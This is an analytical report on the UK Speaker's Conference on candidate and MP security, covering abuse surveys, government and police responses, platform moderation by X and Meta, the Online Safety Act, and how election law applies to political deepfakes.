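# The UK Speaker's Conference on candidate security and deepfake abuse

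## The Conference, its evidence on threats, and its wider recommendations

A Speaker's Conference is a committee of MPs that the Speaker of the House of Commons calls and chairs to examine one subject. The Speaker is impartial between the parties, and the usual purpose is to find common ground on something that concerns the whole House, whereas select committees scrutinise the government. Speaker's Conferences are rare. The Institute for Government's *Speaker's conference* lists eight between 1916 and 2023, most of them about voting rules or parliamentary seats.

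The Commons set up another Speaker's Conference on 14 October 2024 by passing a motion from Lucy Powell, then Leader of the House. The text of the motion is in the House of Commons' *Speaker's Conference* (2024). Threats to candidates had increased during that summer's general election, according to ITV News' *Almost all MPs say they've faced abuse* (2025). MPs also had in mind the murders of two colleagues, Jo Cox in 2016 and Sir David Amess in 2021.

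The motion required the Conference to examine what drives the level of threat against MPs and candidates and how effective the response is. It then had to recommend arrangements for free and fair elections and for protecting candidates and those elected. Sir Lindsay Hoyle, the Speaker, chairs the Conference and appointed the other 14 members. As of March 2026, the Speaker's Conference listed seven Labour MPs, three Conservatives, and one each from the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, Reform UK and the Democratic Unionist Party.

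The Conference can summon witnesses, demand papers, hire legal and specialist advisers and run its proceedings as the Speaker sees fit, and it lasts until the end of the current Parliament. It cannot make law, and ministers, police forces and regulators may accept or reject its recommendations. Earlier conferences have had mixed results. The 1977 conference proposed raising Northern Ireland's seats in the Commons from 12 to 17, and the government did so in time for the 1983 election. The Institute for Government judged that the 2008 conference on the diversity of Parliament led to no concrete change, though it did start a discussion that others continued.

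### The bodies, the law and the timetable

Some of the threats the Conference considered came from new technology, including deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The two main kinds candidates face are false videos about them as politicians and sexually explicit images, which mostly target women.

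The Online Safety Act 2023 is the main UK law on harmful material online. It requires social media companies and other online services to deal with illegal content, and it created new offences for sending certain messages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Electoral Commission, an independent body, oversees elections and regulates political finance. It writes guidance for returning officers, who run the vote in each area, and surveys candidates after elections. Within government, the Defending Democracy Taskforce coordinates work on threats to democracy. The Security Minister chairs the taskforce, which brings together ministers, officials, police and intelligence agencies.

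The Conference took written evidence until 7 February 2025. Party officials and independent MPs, including Jeremy Corbyn, appeared at a hearing on 5 February (Speaker's Conference, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The first report, published on 2 June 2025, dealt mainly with elections and the security of MPs. UK Parliament's *Speaker's Conference on the security of candidates, MPs and elections* lists a second round of hearings after that, with police, prosecutors and justice ministers on 2 July, X and Meta on 9 July, and Ofcom and the online safety minister in September. The second and final report, published on 27 October 2025, covered public attitudes, criminal justice and social media.

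The two reports together contain more than 60 recommendations, by the Speaker's count (Hansard, 2026). The government sent its response to both on 22 December 2025. When Baroness Royall asked in the Lords on 12 February 2026 what ministers would do about the recommendations, Lord Lemos replied for the government that the response should be published after the parliamentary recess (Hansard, 2026). The Conference published it on 5 March, along with separate replies from the police, Parliament's departments, the Sentencing Council, the Electoral Commission and Ofcom.

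### How much abuse there is

The Conference surveyed MPs and their staff for its first report. ITV News reported that 96% of the MPs and 69% of the staff who took part had experienced at least one form of abuse in the role. Of the MPs who answered, 52% said that abuse had left them feeling unsafe, and 49% said it had left them feeling anxious or depressed. Of these MPs, 29% had considered not standing again and 17% had thought about resigning.

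These figures cover only the MPs who chose to respond. MPs who have received serious abuse have more reason to complete a questionnaire about it, so the survey may overstate how common abuse is across all 650 MPs. It may also miss some of the worst cases, because it excludes people whom abuse had already driven out of Parliament. The survey is good evidence of how abuse affects MPs, and that some think of leaving because of it, but weaker evidence of how common these experiences are. The government wrote in its response that "nearly all MPs have experienced it", but a voluntary survey cannot establish that.

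The Electoral Commission (2025) surveyed candidates after the local elections of May 2025, and 61% of respondents reported harassment or security threats during the campaign. Some reported physical attacks, being followed, or threats against people close to them. The 61% is not directly comparable with the 96% for MPs, because it covers a single campaign rather than a person's whole time in the role, and the survey questions were different.

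The government told the Speaker's Conference that over half of candidates had faced abuse or intimidation at the 2024 general election. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which the country's police forces coordinate, wrote that over half had avoided some campaign activity because they feared abuse. It also put the share reporting harassment, abuse or intimidation at "up to 85%" across recent elections. These estimates vary too widely to rely on any one of them. Trends are safer to use, at least where researchers repeatedly ask candidates similar questions. In evidence published by UK Parliament (2026), the director of the Mile End Institute, a research centre at Queen Mary University of London, describes one such series, the Representative Audit of Britain, which covers the general elections of 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024. Even its trends could mislead if the kind of candidate who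 replies changes between elections.

Collignon and Rüdig's survey of people who stood in 2024, reported in *Written evidence Speaker's Conference on the Security of Candidates MPs and Elections*, found that only 9% had reported incidents to the police and 22% to their party. They attributed this to a lack of trust in law enforcement and political institutions. The police chiefs cited the same 9% but said candidates often do not know when abuse becomes a crime. The Electoral Commission's research after the 2024 election gives some support to both explanations. Some candidates in contested seats never heard from the officer who was meant to be their contact, and some said that police had dismissed harassment as freedom of expression. Police records must therefore understate the problem by a wide margin, and surveys, though flawed, are the better guide to its size.

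The government accepted that abuse disproportionately targets women and people from minority ethnic backgrounds. The police chiefs wrote that women standing for election avoid certain campaign activities at significantly higher rates than men, and that the online harassment they receive is more frequent and more personal. In paragraph 137 of its second report, the Conference asked police to count this as a risk factor when they plan for elections. The police agreed and said they would also train their contact officers on violence against women in politics.

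### Why the Conference turned from guards to the threat itself

In its second phase, the Conference looked for ways to reduce the threat itself, The Independent reported. The 2024 general election shows why physical protection could not be enough on its own. Through Operation Regency, the Home Office offered private security to all parliamentary candidates for the first time at a general election. The operation supported 532 events for 206 candidates. This was the highest level of protection, for people at particular risk, and was part of a £31 million package that also paid for police capacity. Fewer than one in twenty of the 4,515 candidates had this protection, for an average of two or three events each, at an election where over half reported abuse.

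A larger security scheme would protect more people but would not stop threatening messages from reaching their phones. It also would not repair the harm that most concerned the Conference in its first report, which found that threats "are dissuading candidates from standing" and making it harder for politicians to meet the public. A guard makes a meeting safer but does little to make it more open. The Conference did not want protection cut, and in paragraph 69 of the first report it asked Parliament's security department to keep adapting to new risks. It argued that protection deals with a threat after someone has made it, and that schools, courts, police and technology companies had to reduce the number of threats.

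### Security, home addresses and identity checks

Parliament protects sitting MPs, but when it dissolves for a general election they stop being MPs and become candidates like any other, so someone else has to protect them. In paragraph 36 of its first report, the Conference asked that responsibility for providing private security pass to the Home Office by default at dissolution. The government replied that it aimed to keep offering the 2024 scheme at future UK parliamentary elections. Parliament's director of security said she had been assured of a smooth handover. Neither amounts to the standing arrangement the Conference had asked for, though the 2024 handover did work.

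Police also had trouble reaching candidates in 2024 because nobody had passed on their contact details. In paragraph 48, the Conference proposed collecting an email address at registration. The government promised a confidential form that candidates can return with their nomination papers, and the Electoral Commission began asking for the details ahead of the 2026 elections without waiting for legislation. Because the form is optional, candidates who ignore it may still be hard to reach. The Commission thinks making it compulsory may require a change in the law.

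In paragraph 57 of its first report, the Conference asked for a full review of electoral law, which the government accepted in part. Among other things, the Conference also wanted home addresses removed from the nomination process entirely, with the ballot paper giving only the constituency where each candidate lives. The government agreed with the principle. Most candidates can already withhold their home address, but if a candidate acts as their own election agent and has no office, the address is still published in the notice of agents. The government said it would let these candidates give a correspondence address instead. Candidates could still choose to have their home address published, an option the Conference had wanted to remove.

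The Conference got most of what it sought on candidate identity. Candidates will have to prove who they are and sign a declaration that they understand it is a crime to give false information on nomination papers. The Conference also wanted address checks, but the government did not promise those. The government presented the identity measures as part of its wider changes to electoral law. Its electoral reform bill, the Representation of the People Bill, was still before the House of Lords in late 2026.

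In the same paragraph, the Conference asked for a power to widen the protected area around a polling station when trouble is likely. Ministers pointed to existing public order law and promised better guidance. They agreed to review section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which bans false statements about a candidate's character, but not to extend it to political claims.

### A code of conduct for campaigning

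Politicians create some of the hostility in politics. In paragraph 28 of its first report, the Conference asked party leaders and the Electoral Commission to work with the Speaker on a code of conduct for campaigning, ready for the next general election. The government agreed and wanted the principles in place sooner, in time for the May 2026 elections.

By then the Commission was more cautious about what it could do. It planned to collect the parties' own codes, identify what they had in common and agree a short set of principles with the parties represented in Parliament. A fuller code would follow after May, once the Commission had seen how the principles worked. It preferred to strengthen the existing voluntary code, because a second one would confuse campaigners. Almost 100 parties fielded candidates in 2024, and many of them are not included in the larger parties' meetings. The Commission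 hoped to reach independents through the briefings that returning officers give.

A voluntary code is weak because it binds the people who were likely to behave well anyway. It has some modest value, since party leaders who have signed one will find it awkward to defend a candidate who breaks it. The Conference also wanted the code to cover hyperbolic threats (second report, paragraph 188), but none of the bodies that responded addressed that point separately.

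### Sentences and the courts

The government had already decided to create a statutory aggravating factor, which a court must treat as making an offence more serious when it passes sentence. It would apply to crimes motivated by hostility to candidates, campaigners, elected representatives or electoral staff. The Conference had considered a separate offence of attacking MPs but preferred the aggravating factor, because the many ways people intimidate politicians would be hard to cover with a single offence.

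In paragraph 133 of the second report, the Speaker's Conference also asked for the aggravating factor to apply broadly. MPs' staff open the post and answer the phone, and they take much of the abuse. The government confirmed that the test would be the offender's motive, whoever the victim was, so an attack on a caseworker out of hatred for the MP would count. It promised to legislate "at the earliest opportunity". The Conference also raised, in paragraph 136, whether misogyny should become an aggravating factor. Ministers said only that they were reviewing the Law Commission's work.

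The Conference doubted that courts were using their existing power to disqualify offenders from elected office. Under the Elections Act 2022, a court must disqualify a person who commits certain offences out of hostility to candidates, campaigners or office-holders, unless the order would be unjust. In paragraph 37 of its first report, the Conference asked for monitoring of these orders, and in paragraph 141 of its second, it asked the government first to make sure that they were "actually being used". The government could not give a figure and was still seeking one from the courts service. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, agreed to consider guidance on the orders, with a consultation from September 2026 and any changes in force from about April 2027.

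Two other requests met objections about the independence of the courts or the way they work. In paragraph 125 of the second report, the Conference asked for targets for finishing election-time cases with a reasonable chance of success within days, before they could affect the vote. The government called specific targets "problematic" because police control the investigation and judges control the timetable, though it noted that prosecutors can already ask for a case to move faster. In paragraph 120, the Conference asked for guidance on restraining orders for cases where the victim is an MP. The Sentencing Council replied that its legal remit is to write guidelines by offence or offender, not by victim.

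### A national police unit

Crimes against politicians are damaging but uncommon, and an officer in a local force may never have handled one. Police already have two networks to help. Operation Bridger supports MPs away from Parliament, and the newer Operation Ford does the same for other elected officials, with a specialist adviser in each force. Even so, the police acknowledged that candidates received inconsistent service in 2024.

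Paragraphs 96 and 97 of the second report proposed a central, senior-led unit for what the Conference called anti-democratic crimes. It would start as a national coordinating office and in time take over investigating crimes that target politicians because of their role. Local forces would remain responsible for protests and for guarding people and buildings.

The government left the police to respond, and they agreed to the first stage. In a letter of January 2026, they proposed a national portfolio under a chief officer, who would coordinate intelligence and set standards while forces kept "local ownership". They wanted to avoid the cost of building a large central unit too early, and to learn how much work Operation Ford would bring before merging it with Bridger. They were still agreeing the job description for the national lead when they wrote. It remains open whether detectives in a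 central unit will ever run these cases, which was the part of the proposal most likely to change what a candidate experiences after reporting a threat.

In paragraph 112, the Conference called for a small specialist team within the prosecution service. A witness from the service had told it in evidence that central oversight already gave prosecutors "a really significant grip" on cases involving MPs. The government's reply to the Conference weakens that assurance. The Conference had asked it, in paragraph 114, to gather full data on crimes against elected officials. The government answered that prosecutors' figures are compiled by hand, depend on individual lawyers telling the central team about a case, and are not reliable enough for this purpose. It did not commit to a specialist team.

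### Schools, and the campaign that ministers refused

The Conference's longest-term proposal, in paragraph 30 of its second report, was to teach citizenship from the first years of primary school. The government accepted the case and promised to look for the earliest chance to make the subject compulsory in primary schools. A revised national curriculum is due in 2027, for teaching from 2028, so any effect on how adults treat politicians is many years off.

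For the nearer term, the Conference asked the Defending Democracy Taskforce to commission research on who abuses politicians and why, on which to base a targeted campaign (paragraph 44). Since that would take time, it also asked for an immediate public campaign, modelled on public health messaging, to counter the idea that abusing politicians is acceptable (paragraph 45). The government took up the research but refused the campaign.

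It gave several reasons. It wanted to understand the perpetrators before addressing them. It feared that a mass campaign would draw attention to the abuse and encourage people inclined to join in. It also argued, citing Professor Karthik Ramanna's evidence to the Conference, that the people most likely to send abuse are the least likely to listen to a government.

The last point is a strong objection to a campaign aimed only at abusers, and the Conference had anticipated it. Its proposal called for unconventional spokespeople, and part of the message was for everyone else. That part would say that most people think threats against politicians are wrong, to put social pressure on the minority who make them. Ramanna's objection does not apply to that part, but the worry about emboldening people does, and neither side had a trial to settle it. Instead of the campaign, ministers planned to publicise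 support for candidates and the penalties for abuse ahead of the May 2026 local elections, and said they would explore a joint appearance by the parties.

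## Abuse of politicians on X and Facebook

Most of the abuse MPs face occurs online, particularly on Facebook and X, according to the Conference's second report, as quoted in Professional Security's *online abuse must stop*. Reducing the threat therefore depends heavily on two companies, X and Facebook's owner, Meta. On 9 July 2025 the Conference questioned Megan Thomas of Meta and Claire Dilé of X, alongside Patrícia Rossini, who studies political communication at the University of Glasgow.

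### Why MPs report less abuse on Instagram

Of the MPs who answered the Conference's survey, 81% had experienced abuse on X and 77% on Facebook, but only 15% on Instagram, according to Byline Times' *‘No Faith’ in X and Meta to Tackle Abuse in Politics* (2025). Similar numbers were active on each platform.

Thomas gave the Speaker's Conference two possible reasons for the level of abuse on Facebook: it is by far the largest platform, with 3 billion monthly users, and people go there for longer political discussions, whereas they use Instagram more to follow influencers and talk about lifestyle. Size cannot be the main reason, because slightly more MPs reported abuse on X, which is smaller than Facebook. Dilé suggested that X carries more risk because its conversations are public, but a politician's Instagram page is usually public too.

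Rossini attributed the difference to the platforms' design. X and Facebook are built mainly around text, which makes hostile replies prominent, and research shows that visible abuse tends to attract more abuse. Instagram gives more prominence to pictures. Her explanation fits the comparison between Facebook and Instagram, which are both owned by Meta. Thomas said that hate speech is about as common on Instagram as on Facebook across all users, yet MPs were five times as likely to report abuse on Facebook. This suggests that the gap has more to do with where political arguments take place and how visible the replies are than with the platforms' rules.

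The survey recorded whether an MP had experienced abuse on a platform but not how much, and an "active" MP might post on X every day and on Instagram once a month. Politicians also face abuse on Instagram. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, told the inquiry that it had collected 560,000 comments on Instagram posts by five leading female politicians. Its machine-learning tool classed one in 25 as toxic, and a fifth of the toxic comments came from people who had abused the same politician more than once. Instagram took no action on 92% of the abusive comments that the group reported. The group's evidence did not name the politicians or their country, so its figures may not apply to British MPs.

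### How the companies judge a threat

Meta removes violent threats against public figures only if it finds them "credible". According to Byline Times, the second report described this as a high bar, with reviewers looking for details such as the place and time of a planned attack. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Attorney General, asked Thomas whether "credible" meant that the sender intended and was able to carry out the threat. She replied that the policy covered implicit and explicit threats, and when he pressed her, she offered to send the details in writing.

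When a politician receives a threatening message, police need to know whether an attack is likely. A candidate who reads the message at home usually cannot tell, and may cancel a public meeting either way. One of the Conference's examples was a post telling the Labour MP Andy McDonald that he would get "a good slap" if he came to Middlesbrough. Meta found no violation when someone first reported the post. More than a year after it appeared, Meta was reviewing it again at the Conference's request.

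X makes a different allowance by having its reviewers consider whether a post "may be a topic of legitimate public interest". The Conference had sent X four posts before the hearing. Dilé said X had suspended two of the accounts and had labelled a third post and sharply reduced its reach. X found nothing wrong with the fourth, a picture of the MP Rupert Lowe with the comment "Most David Amess picture I've ever seen". Members of the Conference took this to mean that Lowe should be murdered as Amess had been. Dilé said it could refer to a physical resemblance, but later promised another review.

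The MPs' reading is the more natural one, but it depends on knowing who Amess was and how he died. Rossini told the Speaker's Conference that no automated system could ever catch such a post, so human reviewers matter. X had 1,486 reviewers. Dilé gave this as the worldwide total, while the second report described them as working in English. X also estimated that 0.017% of posts break its rules, or 85,000 of the 500 million posted each day. This estimate leaves out posts that X wrongly clears, so it is a poor measure of how much abuse MPs receive.

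### Whether moderation has become weaker

The Speaker told Dilé that Twitter used to remove 95% to 96% of the posts Parliament complained about, but that X now removed 45%. Dilé answered that X's enforcement figures were stable. Both could be right, because X's figures cover the whole platform and Parliament's cover only its own complaints. Parliament's figures are more relevant to MPs. Byline Times reported that Parliament's security department now refers only "directly threatening and grossly offensive material" because it knows the platforms will not consider anything else. If the department had already narrowed its referrals when the rate fell to 45%, the figures understate the decline, because the later complaints covered only the most serious material.

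Meta changed its rules in January 2025. Thomas said that the company now concentrated on the most severe harms because users had complained of too much moderation, and that it had seen no dramatic spike in harmful content since. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that a later study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that threats to US lawmakers rose after the change. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". The two sides may again be measuring different things, since politicians are a tiny share of Meta's users and abuse of them could rise steeply without moving the platform-wide average. Thomas herself had told the Conference that MPs have a different experience from other people.

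### Identifying abusers for the police

Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative member of the Conference, said X had refused when police asked it to identify people who had sent him abuse. The second report found that X supplied information in response to less than half of formal police requests and 30% of informal ones. Meta's figure was 85%. The two companies may receive different kinds of request, which could account for some of the gap. X declined to tell the Conference what share of requests it had refused for lack of evidence, so the Conference could not test this explanation.

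Dilé said X sometimes needs more context from the officer, and that it directs police to the formal treaty process between countries when it does not hand over a name voluntarily. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy, told the Speaker's Conference on 3 September 2025 that the Online Safety Act generally gives the regulator no power to make companies cooperate with police. The main exception is the reporting of child sexual exploitation.

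In paragraph 190 of its second report, the Conference asked ministers to review the UK–US Data Access Agreement, which lets British authorities request the content of messages directly from American companies. The government called the agreement "transformative" and promised to work with police to get the most from it, but did not commit to a review. The agreement covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Obese-Jecty said courts had used the Malicious Communications Act, which has a maximum sentence of two years, to deal with some of his abusers. In cases like his, police must still rely on X to cooperate voluntarily or use the slower treaty process.

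### The companies' defence

Thomas said Meta had 40,000 people working on safety and security, including 15,000 content reviewers, and had spent $30 billion on this over ten years. Parliament's online security team has a direct channel to Meta's reviewers. During elections, both companies search more actively for abuse and impersonation of candidates. Thomas added that Meta's systems found 95% of the violence and incitement it removed from Facebook, and 88% of the hateful conduct, before anyone reported it. These percentages cover only what Meta removed, not what it missed, so the post about McDonald would not have lowered them.

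The Conference was unpersuaded and described X's written evidence as "often more evasive than it was informative". It also complained that Meta and X had sent relatively junior witnesses, although their chief executives had appeared before a US Senate committee in January 2024. Its second report said it had "no faith" in the two companies to solve these problems unless the law obliged them to, so it saw no point in recommending wholesale changes to their policies. It did urge X to bring back automated messages, which Meta still uses, that warn people when a post they are about to publish may be abusive.

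### What the law requires when someone threatens an MP

If someone threatens on X to kill an MP, the first question for X is whether the post is a crime. The Online Safety Act made it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death, serious injury, rape or serious financial harm. The sender need not plan to carry out the threat, as it is enough to be reckless about the fear it causes. Other laws, such as the one against harassment, may also apply.

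X must treat the post as illegal if all the relevant information available to it gives it "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. It does not need proof to a criminal standard. Once X knows about the post, it must take it down swiftly. Ofcom sets no deadline because 24 hours might be reasonable for one post and far too long for another during a riot. For crimes on the Act's priority list, which includes harassment, platforms must also take steps to prevent the material from appearing.

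It makes no difference that the target is an MP. Samantha Dixon, a Labour member, asked Ofcom whether Meta's "credible" test was compatible with the law. Bunting would not discuss a particular company, but said that a platform could not use a different threshold for threats from the one in UK law. A reckless threat to kill is a crime even if it gives no time or place, so Meta would leave some illegal threats online if it applied its test strictly in Britain.

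Ofcom examines whether a company's systems for finding and removing illegal material are good enough. It does not rule on individual posts, so if X leaves a threat up, the MP cannot ask Ofcom to order its removal. Ofcom can fine the company or, as a last resort, ask a court to block the service in the UK. Bunting acknowledged in September 2025 that this last power was still unproven.

A threat to kill is easy to identify, but most crimes of this kind depend on what the sender intended or knew, which a platform cannot see. Wright told Ofcom that its test risked being circular, because a platform needs grounds to infer an offence and there is no offence without the mental element. He feared that Ofcom would end up expecting platforms to remove posts only when the crime was obvious from the post itself. Bunting replied that the context, and sometimes the words alone, would often be enough, but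 he accepted that there would be "a very wide grey area". He did not want to say in advance where the line lay, but said Ofcom would look at whether each company made its judgements carefully and systematically.

This approach can work for a regulator that oversees about 100,000 services, but it did not resolve Wright's concern. The post about Lowe contains no explicit threat, and a "good slap" would probably not count as serious injury. In such cases, the companies the Conference had lost faith in still make the first judgement.

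In paragraph 190, the Conference asked Ofcom to pay particular attention to whether platforms apply extra tests before removing illegal content about public figures. The government agreed with the principle and said politicians must not have less protection than other users. Ofcom confirmed that the duty to remove illegal content applies whoever the target is. It planned to finish reviewing how one major platform handles illegal terror and hate content by April 2026, and then extend the work to other platforms. It did not promise to check specifically whether platforms apply extra tests to content about public figures.

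### Lawful abuse and free expression

Much of the abuse MPs receive is cruel but legal. Obese-Jecty told Ofcom he had received hundreds of comments in a few weeks, some plainly criminal and many below the criminal threshold. The Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict lawful abuse for adults. It relies instead on extra duties for the largest services, known as Category 1, which were not yet in force when the government replied. Ofcom planned to consult on these duties in 2026.

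These services will have to enforce their own terms consistently, so a company that bans the abuse of politicians must remove it every time. But each company writes its own terms, so it could comply by banning less, and Meta had already loosened its rules in January 2025. The largest services must also let adults filter out some kinds of abuse and avoid users who have not verified their identity. Wright pointed out that using these filters is a lot to ask of politicians, who are supposed to hear from the people they represent. Jessica Zucker of Ofcom said the regulator was looking at milder tools, such as moving the worst replies to the bottom or putting a warning screen over them.

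Kanishka Narayan, the online safety minister, gave evidence on 9 September, two days into the job. He told the Speaker's Conference that the powers over illegal content were robust, but that it was hard to balance preventing harm from lawful abuse with free expression. The government's later response noted that political speech has enhanced protection under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the largest platforms must take particular care with content of democratic importance.

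That care is reasonable because voters need to be able to criticise politicians harshly, and a company that fears a fine will tend to remove anything doubtful. Software is also poor at telling a threat from sarcasm or a quotation. Identity checks also have drawbacks. Thomas said that some gay people and survivors of domestic abuse need anonymity. Rossini doubted that removing it would help much, since people also post abuse from accounts showing their children and pets.

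This is a strong argument against making platforms delete lawful insults, but a much weaker one against requiring equal treatment for illegal threats, which free expression does not protect, whoever receives them. The Conference mostly avoided calling for lawful insults to be deleted. In paragraph 205, it suggested that future law might ban separate standards for threats against politicians, or require warnings before people post abuse, which would still leave them free to post. The government repeated that the threshold should be the same for everyone and pointed to the coming Category 1 duties, which may include prompts.

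### Algorithms and researchers' access to data

The Conference saw signs that the platforms' algorithms favour inflammatory posts because these keep people engaged. X and Meta denied this, arguing that advertisers do not want to appear beside abuse. That gives the companies a reason to limit abuse, but a heated argument can hold people's attention without containing anything an advertiser would object to. Rossini said engagement clearly affects what people see, but she did not know how much weight hostile engagement carries. She cautioned against relying on the companies' own accounts, but said that X charges researchers high fees for data and that colleagues had found it practically impossible to get data from Meta.

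In paragraph 191 the Conference asked for a data access system with "maximum transparency". The government already had the power to create one under the Data (Use and Access) Act, and said it would consult "in due course". Ofcom had published three options in July 2025. Until ministers choose one, British researchers have less access than those in the European Union, though Rossini doubted that even the planned access would provide enough data.

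Ofcom can demand information about algorithms and watch them operate. Wright expected the companies to resist by claiming disclosure would be disproportionate, and Bunting said Ofcom was prepared to go to court. Ofcom also proposed that platforms stop recommending a post that shows signs of being illegal until a moderator has checked it. This would limit the spread of a threat during the hours when it does most damage, and platforms could resume recommending posts that moderators found lawful. Ofcom told the Speaker's Conference that it would publish its final decision in autumn 2026.

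### Scrutiny by Parliament and a code for elections

The Conference wanted Parliament to keep a close watch on how Ofcom uses the Act. In paragraph 200, it called for a regular report with data on compliance and enforcement, and an assessment of whether users' experience had changed. Ofcom replied by listing what it already did, including six select committee hearings in 2025 and a new report on the industry's progress, but did not agree to the report the Conference had specified. Ministers promised to give committees advance notice where possible, and mentioned the review of the Act that they were already required to carry out.

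The conference asked in paragraph 207 for Ofcom to have enough money for the work. The government said that 452 Ofcom staff worked on online safety in 2023/24 and that funding was settled until 2027/28.

The Conference's most concrete new proposal, in paragraph 206, was that the government consider requiring Ofcom to write an elections code of practice for social media, possibly through the electoral reform bill. Companies have a reason to follow Ofcom's codes because doing so counts as complying with the Act. An elections code could turn the companies' voluntary practices, such as searching for abuse on candidates' accounts, into measures that Ofcom can check. It might also help independent candidates. X told the Conference that it gives political parties a special address for reporting abuse, which is of little use to a candidate without a party. But a code alone could not make platforms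 remove lawful abuse, because codes set out how to meet duties that Parliament has already created.

The government answered this together with the request in paragraph 204 to prepare options for further regulation before they were needed. It said it would keep the Act under review, listen to MPs and candidates, and support Ofcom in developing its existing codes. It also planned to speak to the major platforms before the May 2026 elections, but it did not commit to an elections code.

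## False videos of candidates and the law on election statements

Platforms must remove illegal content, so their duties over a false video of a candidate depend on whether the video is illegal. The two most relevant offences are section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which protects candidates at elections, and the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act, which applies at any time and to any target. Neither mentions deepfakes, but a minister told the Lords in May 2024, shortly before the general election, that these and other offences "already address the use of deepfakes to malignly influence elections" (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 8th May 2024* (2024)). A fake video of a Conservative MP cast doubt on that claim in 2025.

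### What section 106 prohibits

Under section 106, it is an offence to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, before or during an election, for the purpose of affecting that candidate's result. The section does not cover opinions, such as calling a candidate useless. Falsely saying that a candidate has a conviction for fraud can be a crime, because that is a statement of fact about her personally. Someone who posts a lie as a joke, or to earn advertising money, may not have the required purpose of affecting the result.

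The accused has a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. The Conference called this the defence of "honest belief", but a person who honestly believes a wild rumour and repeats it without checking could still be guilty. The defence is little help to someone who makes a deepfake, since they know the candidate never said the words. It is far more useful to people who share one, because a convincing video is a reason to believe what it shows.

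An offender under section 106 faces a fine and a three-year ban from the Commons, and if the winning candidate is guilty, the court cancels the result. Candidates can also ask a civil court for an injunction to stop someone repeating the statement, and they need only initial evidence that it is false. The injunction is the only part of section 106 that could work before polling day, but it is of limited use against an anonymous account.

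### Personal and political lies: the Woolas case

The best-known modern case concerns Phil Woolas, the Labour MP for Oldham East and Saddleworth, who held his seat in May 2010 by 103 votes. His campaign literature claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had sought the support of Muslim extremists who advocated violence, had refused to condemn threats against Woolas, and had broken a promise to live in the constituency. In November 2010 a special election court found that all three claims breached section 106. It cancelled Woolas's election and barred him from the Commons for three years.

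The High Court reviewed the decision a month later and upheld the findings about extremists, but overturned the one about where Watkins lived. A candidate's choice of whose votes to seek is normally a political matter, but the leaflets suggested that Watkins was willing to condone violence, which is an accusation about his personal character. The claim that he had broken a promise about where he would live concerned his reliability as a politician, so section 106 did not apply even though the claim was false.

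The law therefore does not cover many lies that could lose a candidate votes. It is also slow. Watkins waited six months for a ruling, even though nobody doubted who had published the leaflets. A candidate who finds a deepfake of themselves a week before polling day may have no idea who made it.

### The false communications offence

Under the Online Safety Act, a person commits the false communications offence if they send information they know to be false, intend it to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see the message, and have no reasonable excuse.

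Someone who shares a fake video believing it is real does not commit this offence. Neither does someone who knows it is fake but only wants to change how people vote, because losing an election is not in itself psychological or physical harm. Under section 106, prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused knew the statement was false, but the statement must be about the candidate as a person. A deliberate lie about a candidate's politics can therefore fall outside both offences.

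### The Freeman and Connolly videos

In October 2025 a fake video appeared to show George Freeman, a Conservative MP, announcing that he was defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). Freeman later told the Commons that he thought he was the first parliamentary victim of such an attack (Parallel Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*). He argued that the law should protect everyone, not just politicians, from having their identity stolen.

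The video was false, and whether an MP is changing party is a question of fact. *Second reading briefing*, which the fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote for MPs considering the Representation of the People Bill, says it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement" under section 106. A court could well decide that it does, since a video of a man saying he is joining another party makes the same claim as a leaflet would. The government also assumes that some deepfakes can break section 106, as its response includes them in the illegal content that platforms must deal with.

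The clearest obstacle to applying section 106 was that no general election was under way. Freeman was a sitting MP, not a candidate, so nobody could have been trying to affect his result in the sense that the section requires. But the video would probably have fallen outside section 106 even during an election campaign. A politician's party membership is plainly political, and if a broken promise about where to live was political in the Woolas case, it is hard to see how a change of party could be personal. Freeman's lawyers might argue that the video made him look treacherous, but the Woolas ruling weighs against that argument. If the fake video had instead shown him confessing to taking a bribe, section 106 could have applied during an election.

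A prosecution for false communications would probably fail whether or not an election was under way. Whoever made the video must have known it was false, but police would need evidence that they intended to cause real distress or physical harm, not just confusion or embarrassment. Mortimer notes that the politician might sue for defamation, but that would be expensive and the account responsible is often anonymous.

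In the same month, a fake video claimed that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, which she went on to win. In the UK, another part of section 106 makes it an offence to knowingly publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to get another candidate elected. The statement does not have to be about the candidate's personal character. A video like the one about Connolly could therefore be a crime in a British election, whereas a fake defection probably would not be, although both could persuade a candidate's supporters to vote for someone else or stay at home. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the publisher wanted to help another candidate, which would be difficult if the publisher only wanted to cause chaos.

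### What the Conference heard about deepfakes

The British Computer Society, the professional body for people who work in IT, sent the Conference the results of an April 2024 survey to which just under 1,500 IT professionals responded. Penketh (2025), in *BCS’ Response to the Speaker’s Conference*, reports that 65% believed AI-generated audio and video could influence the result of the coming general election. Respondents thought public education and technical measures such as labels and watermarks would do most to limit the damage. 92% said that political parties should agree to publish where and how they use AI in their campaigns. Only 8% were optimistic about a pact in which large technology companies had promised "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections.

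The survey is better evidence about the technology than about voters. IT professionals may know how easy it is to make a fake, but they have no special knowledge of whether it changes votes. It is also easy to agree that something "could" influence an election. Penketh does not give the questions' wording or explain how the society chose the respondents, and people already worried about deepfakes may have been more likely to reply.

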